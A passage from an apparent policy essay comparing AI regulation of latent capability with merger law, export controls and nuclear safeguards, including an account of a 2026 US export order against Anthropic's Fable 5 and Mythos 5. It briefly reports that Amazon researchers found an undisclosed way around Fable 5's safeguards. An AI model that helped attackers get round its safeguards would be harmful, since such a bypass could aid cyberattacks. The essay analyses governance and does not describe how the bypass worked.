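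However, potential entry is unusually easy to assess for medical devices. A company needs the regulator's permission to begin human trials and again to sell the device, so outsiders can tell roughly how far a project has got, and published research gives the odds of reaching the market from each stage. The approval process also keeps newcomers out for years. An AI developer can start a large training run without telling anybody outside the company and its suppliers, and a rival can catch up in months. A regulator could still look for an active AI project, but it would need access to the company to know how advanced the project was.

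### The American and European guidelines

Between the two decisions, in December 2023, the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued new merger guidelines. *Guideline 4*, on potential entrants, takes a broader view of ability than Davila did. Officials start from objective evidence, such as whether a company has enough resources, already sells in a related market or has entered similar markets before. They also consider whether it could gain the skills it lacks, alone or with a partner other than the firm it wants to buy. Under that approach, Meta's lack of trainers would have mattered less.

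The guideline also gives more weight to internal discussions. If a company considered entering the market on its own instead of merging, officials will generally take that as a sign that it probably would have entered. The suggestion about Beat Saber in September 2021 would therefore count against Meta, although the executive soon had doubts. For perceived competition, objective evidence can be enough to show that a firm is likely to influence the market, whereas Davila had asked for proof of an actual effect.

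The biggest difference concerns probability. Under the guideline, the more concentrated the market is, the lower the chance of entry that can justify concern. This makes sense if officials care about the expected loss to customers,

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times G$$

where $p$ is the probability that the company would have entered and $G$ is what customers would have gained if it had. Suppose, with invented figures, that entry into a near-monopoly would save customers $100 million a year and has a probability of 30 percent, while entry into a more competitive market would save them $20 million and has a probability of 60 percent. The expected losses are $30 million and $12 million. A test that requires more than 50 percent would catch only the smaller one.

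Defenders of the fixed test usually argue that $G$ is also a guess, and that an agency could justify blocking almost any deal by imagining a large enough benefit. This worry is reasonable in merger cases, where the companies lose a lawful deal if the agency is wrong. It matters even more for AI, which some people think could kill everyone. With a $G$ that large, even a tiny probability would justify a rule, so a regulator who multiplies the two needs some minimum standard of evidence for both.

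Merger guidelines do not bind the courts. Contreras used the 2023 guidelines to support his view that a market can include products that do not yet exist, but he did not apply their presumption about concentrated markets. The Trump administration had kept the guidelines in place as of January 2026, according to BCLP's *Seal the Valve, but Not the Deal* (2026).

The European Commission opened a review of its merger guidelines in May 2025 and planned to adopt new ones in 2026. Under the 2004 guidelines it set out to replace, a merger with a potential competitor can harm competition if two conditions are met. The potential competitor must already restrain the firms in the market or be significantly likely to grow into an effective competitor, and there must be too few other potential entrants to maintain the pressure after the merger. Evidence that the company planned to enter on a significant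 scale helps to prove the case. Under the same guidelines, a merger of two important innovators can also harm competition while their products are still in development, which is the situation Contreras faced in 2026.

### Applying the lesson to AI developers

Judges in these cases have asked what specific means a company would use to enter the market, and roughly when. An AI regulator could ask similar questions about a developer acquiring a dangerous ability. Money and talented staff would justify a closer look at the developer, but a reserved block of chips with a delivery date, a training run in progress or a team with a deadline would be much better evidence that it is about to acquire that ability.

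Safe Superintelligence, which still has no product, falls between Meta and JenaValve. It exists to build very capable AI, so its purpose is clearer than Meta's interest in fitness was, and it expects Nvidia's chips within a year. But outsiders cannot see how far its research has progressed. A judge who applied Davila's standard would probably accept that it is trying to build a frontier model but doubt any particular date for it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more like JenaValve's valve in March 2026, because it already worked although the public could not use it.

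Merger law is less help in finding such companies, because a review begins only when firms propose a deal. Firms have to report large deals and wait before completing them, and the authorities can then demand their files. If Meta had never tried to buy Within, no court would have examined whether Meta could make a fitness app. Even Edwards's purchase of JC Medical escaped advance review, and the FTC could examine the two deals together only because the second was larger. A developer that trains a model for its own use may never do anything that would trigger a similar review. The nearest equivalent is the EU rule that developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the compute limit, which makes training itself a reportable event.

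The two kinds of law also have different purposes. When a court finds that a company could enter a market, it protects that ability. If the FTC had won against Meta, Meta would have remained free to build a fitness app, and the agency would have welcomed it. An AI regulator would use a similar finding to make a developer slow down, accept inspections or guard its model more closely. If a court makes a mistaken finding in a merger case, the companies lose a deal but can continue their research. If an AI regulator overestimates a developer and stops a training run, the research is lost or delayed, along with any good it would have done.

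Companies in both settings have reason to understate what they can do. Meta emphasised the skills it lacked. Edwards and JenaValve told the court that JenaValve was short of money and struggling to manufacture its valves, although JenaValve had given Edwards much more optimistic sales projections when it was trying to sell itself. AI developers likewise have reason to emphasise their capabilities to investors and understate them to regulators.

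## Export controls on items and on their uses

In the merger cases, judges weighed a company's resources and plans together to predict what it would do. Export control officials instead have separate rules for what goods can do, whoever buys them, and for what a particular buyer will do with them. Both kinds of rules cover dual-use goods. In the United States, they are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

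### Listed items and dangerous uses

An exporter starts with the control list, in which officials describe items by technical performance. For machine tools the measure is how precisely they cut. For AI chips it is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. The strictest American controls begin at a TPP of 4,800. The same entry applies to the chip whether the buyer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory, although officials consider the buyer and the country when deciding whether to grant a licence.

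Lists are easy to apply, because an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether an item is covered. But weapons programmes also use pumps, valves and computers that are too ordinary to list. To cover these, governments added end-use controls, known as "catch-all" rules, in the early 1990s, partly because Iraq had bought unlisted goods for its weapons programmes. Under the American rules, a company needs a licence to export even an unlisted pump if it has "knowledge" that the buyer will use it to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. Similar rules cover military and military-intelligence uses in a smaller group of countries.

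The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning others. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. A seller who notices such a sign has to ask questions, and cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to. Sellers therefore have less to gain from staying ignorant than they do under other laws that depend on what a company knows.

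Under the European Union's catch-all clause, Article 4 of its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, an exporter of an unlisted item needs authorisation if its national authority informs it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is already aware of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend this to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. By contrast, an American company that knows of such a use must stop and apply for a licence without waiting for instructions.

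In the United States, BIS can also supply the knowledge itself, by writing privately to a company that a certain kind of export carries an unacceptable risk of a prohibited use. The company then needs a licence for those exports. BIS can send these "is informed" letters without consulting the public. S&P Global (2026) reported testimony by the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, that it also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used the letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, often before issuing public rules. Nvidia received one about its best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before BIS published general restrictions.

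Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in California shows the technology to an engineer who is a citizen of Iran, the law treats this as an export to Iran, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, so the engineer has to learn something about how it works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 explanation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

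### Computer limits in the 1990s

Any control list based on performance needs a threshold, and the best-documented example of how such thresholds change is the American controls on powerful computers. Officials measured these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, civilian buyers in about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, could have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers there was 2,000. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 in 1999 and to 85,000 in January 2001, and a year later it announced a limit of 190,000. The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

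The limits rose because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the US government had classified its Power Mac G4 desktop as a weapon. Dealers around the world sold such machines, and buyers could link several small computers to do the work of a large one. A limit that covered office computers would have overwhelmed officials with license applications without keeping computing power from a determined weapons laboratory.

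Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart worked out what a workable limit would need in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study that the government commissioned before it set the 1996 limits. There have to be important military tasks that cannot be done well without powerful computers. Some country of concern must have the scientists and the military programme to take advantage of them. And the computers must be controllable, which depends on how large and expensive they are, how many exist, who sells them and whether they need the maker's support. The limit $T$ then has to lie between two bounds:

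$$L(t) < T \le U$$

$L(t)$ is the performance of the best machines that governments can no longer control at time $t$, and $U$ is the performance that the military task requires. An export limit below $L$ is unenforceable, and one above $U$ lets the buyer do the task. If $L$ starts at 5,000 MTOPS and doubles every 18 months, it reaches a $U$ of 20,000 MTOPS in three years, after which no workable limit exists.

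Goodman and his colleagues put $L$ at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The government set the civilian limit at that higher level. In 1998 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, objected that the study had too little evidence that machines at this level were uncontrollable, and that the government had not properly assessed what other countries could do with them. The objection matters because exporters benefit from a high estimate of $L$. Still, the 1999 desktop suggests that the study was right that $L$ was rising.

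In a 1998 follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer considered computers that customers could expand after delivery. They proposed looking at the performance an end user could attain without the maker's help, which might be far higher than the original machine's. This is close to the idea of latent capability, applied to equipment.

End-use rules still applied to computers below the limits. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to selling computers to a nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and paid $8.5 million. An ordinary civilian customer could have bought similar machines without a licence.

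For AI, the gap between $L$ and $U$ may close from both sides. The amount of computing that strangers can easily obtain ($L$) is rising, as it was in the 1990s, but better training methods also reduce the amount that a given dangerous ability requires ($U$). A limit on training compute could therefore become obsolete faster than the limits on computers did.

### Model weights and remote chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put AI models on the control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world. It covered models with private weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best model with public weights. BIS had in effect written $L$ into the rule, so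 that the limit would rise automatically as public models improved.

BIS's reasons were mostly about capability. It said that advanced models could help amateurs make weapons or support cyberattacks, and that sending them abroad, even to an ally, raised the risk that somebody would steal them or pass them on. It also noted that a poorly protected model could lead to harm even without malicious intent.

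Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so no developer ever had to apply for a licence under it. A new rule formally repealed it only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations, but unenforced, throughout the dispute in June 2026.

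Meanwhile, controls on chips had continued, with some tightened and others loosened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, far above the listed level, so the change resembles the raising of limits on computers, except that sellers still have to apply for a licence.

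The November rule deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally have shipped to it in China. Under the new rule, anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

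Two details of the rule look like lessons from the 1990s. Officials add up the computing power of linked data centres, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The rule also covers a change of use after the chips arrive. For example, it applies to a data centre that begins to supply these customers above the limit, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

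BIS calls this an end-use control, but it applies whether or not the use is dangerous. It covers a Chinese company that wants 800 chips to design shampoo bottles but not one that wants 100 chips to design missiles, though other end-use rules would apply to the missile designer. The rule depends on what the exporter knows about the customer's address and the amount of computing, so it is closer to a limit on capability for a group of countries. BIS can defend this on practical grounds, since a data centre can count a customer's chips much more reliably than it can find out what they are for.

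### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department intervened three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and less restricted versions of its June model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an individual licence before giving either model to any country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story in NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

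The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

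The letter was an "is informed" letter that cited the rule on military-intelligence uses. That rule concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied equally to a civilian from Canada. Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible. Lutnick also cited a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

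The larger legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under BIS's earlier opinions, a company that hosted software in the United States and let foreigners use it remotely was not exporting it, as long as they could not download it or obtain the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

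The government has two possible answers. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's outputs might be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Foreign laboratories can also copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. A Harvard Law Review piece casts doubt on both arguments. The letter named the models, not their outputs, and the regulations do not treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. The November rule on chips avoids this difficulty because it requires the licence for the chips and treats the remote service as their use. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23.

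### Two accounts of the vulnerability

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its computing suppliers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Neither side disputes that the workaround existed, but they disagree about how much it mattered and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it.

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the method could help produce a working cyber weapon, that officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the export order as a reluctant last resort. Kessler told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's "dissemination". He would not confirm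 that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, describes a narrow method that revealed a small number of minor, already known flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. After two more weeks of review, it reported that Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate one of the flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

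The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. The company named the models it had compared, whereas the Commerce Department published nothing. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. But all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws described in the report than about what a better version of the method would get the model to do, since Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

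It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to act. Neither of its two statements mentions a request to withdraw the model. Four House members asked Lutnick about it in a June 18 letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. They included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the next month. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, what standard the department had applied, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

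### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. His letter listed the approved organisations in an annex. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the wording quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

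This order of events makes sense to an export official. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had considered "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that goods end up with someone other than the declared buyer. A bank on a list is a known end user that can be held to its promises. Fable 5 was the safer product, but it went to hundreds of millions of unvetted people.

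For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interferes with harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing for joint research. The June 26 letter had already recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

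### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No export order was involved, but OpenAI said the government had asked for the restriction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, twelve days after the announcement.

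The Center for American Progress, a policy group close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing because the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The group distrusts this administration in particular, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy. In early August, officials reportedly completed the voluntary review framework required by Executive Order 14409 but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release information about it.

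The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. A developer breaks no published rule by launching a model without asking anyone. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that the agency has other ways to restrict a model if its developer skips the voluntary process.

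The critics are right about the effect. Every frontier developer has foreign customers, so after June each had to assume that the government could stop a launch within hours. An ordinary licensing system would give the government the same power, but normally with published criteria, a deadline for officials and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the new arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Defenders could say that published criteria take years to write and that the government had a few days, but that justifies one emergency letter better than an unpublished framework two months later.

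### What the order targeted

The June order applied an end-use rule in an unusual way. Lutnick's letter restricted two named products worldwide without identifying a dangerous use or a suspected user. In effect, he added two items to a control list without the technical description that a list entry needs. If he had written one, OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-5.5 met it, and Congress could have asked why it did or did not.

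The department was concerned about what a foreign user might get out of Fable 5 by defeating its safeguards. That concern is about capability, but it is narrower than a concern about what Anthropic itself could do. The company could already run the model without safeguards the day before the launch, and nobody had ordered it to stop. The letter made no finding about Anthropic's purpose. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety, which is a complaint about its conduct, but the licence requirement did not depend on that accusation.

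A regulator who asks what users can get from a model should also ask what they could get without it. A restriction on one model achieves little if a Chinese model that anyone can use will do the same thing, a problem Goodman and his colleagues would have recognised. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each way around a model's safeguards by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first of these, according to Anthropic's evidence. A standard like this would give officials something to measure, although the developers who drafted it have an interest in low scores.

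Export control is limited as a model for AI regulation because it governs transfers, not possession or development. An American company may own any machine tool it likes and needs a licence only to send one abroad. If Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 on its own servers and let only American staff use it, the company would have needed no export licence, however dangerous the model was. Under the deemed-export rule, a company may also need a licence before foreign employees can handle controlled weights. The government's power over an internal model then depends on the nationality of the people who work on it, which has very little to do with how dangerous the model is. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could exclude researchers whom the company needs to fix the problem.

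These rules don't cover American users either. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality on June 12, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto lost access. Lutnick also could not have used the letter to make Anthropic test its next model or pause a training run. Anthropic made its promises about early access and information in the talks to get the order lifted, so no regulation requires the next developer to make them.

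## Nuclear safeguards and states that could build a weapon

The nuclear nonproliferation system, unlike export controls, covers what a country does at home with its own equipment. A country is allowed to own everything it needs to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of this material goes into a weapon.

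### The bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, these members keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to pursue disarmament.

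The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton explain in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the negotiators understood what this gap allowed, and that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one in an emergency. A member may therefore enrich uranium, separate plutonium and stockpile both under inspection. It may also leave the treaty on 90 days' notice if it thinks its security requires it.

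The nearest thing to a definition is a test of purpose. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee in 1968 that a country would probably be in breach if the facts showed that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive. His examples were building a prototype and making parts that have no other use. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, reports that the negotiators eventually agreed on purpose criteria of this kind. Bailey explained to the Australian government, in *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*, that research with a peaceful purpose could be lawful even if it would help with a bomb.

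The treaty's central promise, as written, depends on intent, and governments have struggled to apply it. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article, finds very little guidance on what makes a use of nuclear energy peaceful, though US officials have published some warning signs, such as unmarked nuclear facilities. The treaty also has no procedure for deciding that a member has broken it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In 2005 the State Department concluded that Iran was trying to manufacture weapons, partly because Iran had hidden its nuclear work for nearly 20 years and had no good economic reason for it. Some experts disputed that apparent intentions could prove a breach, and by 2010 the department called the issues behind its conclusion "unresolved".

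The bargain also spreads the capability it is meant to contain. *Latency* (2022), a book chapter that uses statistics on members of the nonproliferation regime, finds that membership increases a country's ability to acquire a weapon quickly, because members get access to civilian nuclear technology.

### Counting material

Inspectors avoid most arguments about purpose by checking material instead. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material of certain kinds and the facilities that hold it. The IAEA then compares the records with what its inspectors measure, and uses cameras and seals to keep track of the material between visits. The basic calculation for a plant over a period is

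$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (B + R - S) - E$$

where $B$ is the amount at the beginning, $R$ is what the plant received or produced, $S$ is what it shipped out or used up, and $E$ is the amount that inspectors find at the end. If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg, it should have 220 kg left. If inspectors find 217 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA decides how large a gap matters using the "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* quotes the agency's definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Critics object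 that even a fairly unsophisticated country could build its first weapon with less.

Measurement error is harder to fix. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its total could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone therefore can't show that no plutonium has been diverted from a large plant, and inspectors partly make up for this with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

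The advantage of this method is that a government breaks its agreement if it diverts nuclear material or fails to declare it, whatever it meant to do with the material. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA's board may also report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that nothing has gone missing. This gives the country a reason to keep good records and cooperate. Few AI laws have an equivalent, although a regulator could treat missing computing logs as a violation without proving that the developer had used the chips for anything dangerous.

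The method works much less well for material that a government never declares. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they checked its declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement completed in 1997. A government that signs it must supply more information and let inspectors into more places, including some that hold no declared material. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute with other governments.

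Even with the protocol, the IAEA has little authority over weapons work that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that the agency had no mandate to look for "every computer study on weaponization".

### Breakout time

Once inspectors know how much material a country has and how fast it can produce more, analysts can estimate its breakout time, which is how long the country would take to make enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to do so. In effect, breakout time measures only the country's latent capability to produce that material.

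Before the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They designed the deal to extend that to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

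That figure covers only the time needed to make fissile material, though people often took it as the time Iran needed to get a bomb. Levite and Dalton think a country needs five things to be on the verge of having nuclear weapons: fissile material, a working warhead, a missile or aircraft to deliver it, armed forces that can store and use it, and a strategy for holding the option without being forced to give it up. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make a weapon.

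If a country can work on the material and the warhead at the same time, then

$$T_{\text{weapon}} \ge \max(T_{\text{material}},\; T_{\text{warhead}})$$

Suppose a warhead takes six months to build. If breakout time falls from a year to two weeks, the wait for a weapon falls only from twelve months to six. Reducing breakout time further doesn't shorten the wait.

It still makes sense to concentrate on material, because enrichment needs large, specialised plants that inspectors can visit, whereas a few dozen people can work on a warhead in ordinary buildings. Once a country has taken its material to a secret site, outsiders may not know how the rest of the work is going. Breakout time is therefore a better estimate of how long other governments have to react than of how long the country needs to build a weapon. It also assumes that the country acts openly. Levite and Dalton point out that a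 secret effort, or "sneak-out", would presumably take longer, and that nobody can estimate the difference with much confidence.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Scholars use several words for countries that could build a weapon but haven't, including "latent." *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) treats latency as a question of how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. Sagan also criticizes loose claims, such as Greenpeace's 2005 statement that 35 to 40 countries could build bombs within several months. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count a country as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Neither definition depends on what the government wants, and in this respect both resemble the definition of latent capability for AI developers.

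Levite and Dalton use "latency" differently, to mean the capability that a country accumulates through peaceful or other military programmes without any plan to create a weapons option. They describe a country as hedging if it deliberately develops the capability but holds back from building a weapon for the time being. The most advanced form of hedging is the nuclear threshold, where the country could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. A country that has made the fissile cores and other parts of a weapon has passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them.

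These categories describe governments' behaviour well, but they are hard to apply. Two countries with identical plants and stockpiles could fall into different categories because only one has a plan, and Levite and Dalton expect intelligence about leaders' intentions to be less reliable than other evidence. The distinction between latency and hedging would be just as hard to apply to AI. Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at attacking software would count as latency. If another company had trained the same skill on purpose and withheld the model, that would count as hedging, although a thief who copied either model would gain the same capability.

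Levite and Dalton's answer is to infer purpose from the pattern of a whole programme. The IAEA already applies two tests to a country's declarations. Correctness means that what the government declared is accurate, and completeness means that it left nothing out. Drawing on earlier work at Carnegie, they would add three more:

- Compatibility: whether the scale, timing and justification of each activity match its stated peaceful purpose.
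- Cohesion: whether separate activities fit together as a known route to a weapon.
- Consistency: whether the programme has the normal features of a civilian one, such as attention to safety, environmental rules and liability.

Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so a stockpile enriched to 60 percent is hard to reconcile with a plan to generate electricity. An analyst can see this mismatch without knowing what Iran's leaders say in private. An AI regulator could likewise question a company that said it was building a customer-service model but was buying data on viruses.

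The cohesion test is riskier. South Korea has reactors, missiles and excellent engineers, and an analyst looking for a route to a weapon could see one in that combination. The test also relies on the routes earlier programmes took, so a government with a new method might pass it. The three tests seem most useful for choosing which programmes to investigate, and rather weak as proof.

### Japan

Japan has had many of the technical capabilities for nuclear weapons since the 1970s and could probably build one within months, according to Levite and Dalton. At the end of 2023 it held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for more than 1,000 weapons at 8 kg each. It held about four times as much in Britain and France. Few countries without nuclear weapons are more latent by Sagan's definition.

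Yet hardly anyone outside East Asia worries about it. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) names Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as countries that everybody knows could build a bomb quickly, but says few if any foreign observers think they are trying to.

In January 2003, Japan admitted that its accounts for the reprocessing plant at Tokai were 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. That was more than 25 significant quantities. Japan later revised the figure to 59 kg and attributed much of the original gap to poor estimates of how much had gone into waste. There was no crisis, and in 2004 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

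Japan's lenient treatment may partly reflect its relationship with the United States, which agreed in 1988 to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing but has never given South Korea, another ally, equivalent permission. Japan's stockpile also seems to do poorly on the compatibility test, because its reactors have used very little of the plutonium. But Japan had reported the shortage itself, accepted the Additional Protocol early and let inspectors in. This openness is better evidence than its alliances, and a regulator could ask anyone for the same openness.

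A state's openness today doesn't settle what a later government will want, and its plutonium will still be there when that government takes office. Japan's prime minister announced in 2025 that the government would review its long-standing principles against nuclear weapons, and met strong opposition at home.

### Iraq before 2003

The United States inferred a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that did not exist. A National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 judged that Saddam Hussein's government was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Key evidence included an order for high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for rockets.

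Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme before 1991, had obstructed inspectors for years afterwards, and could not prove that it had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons. Analysts reasoned that a government with nothing to hide would not behave like this, so the worse interpretation seemed natural.

By March 7, 2003, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that day that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restore his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and that he had stayed ambiguous about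 what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran.

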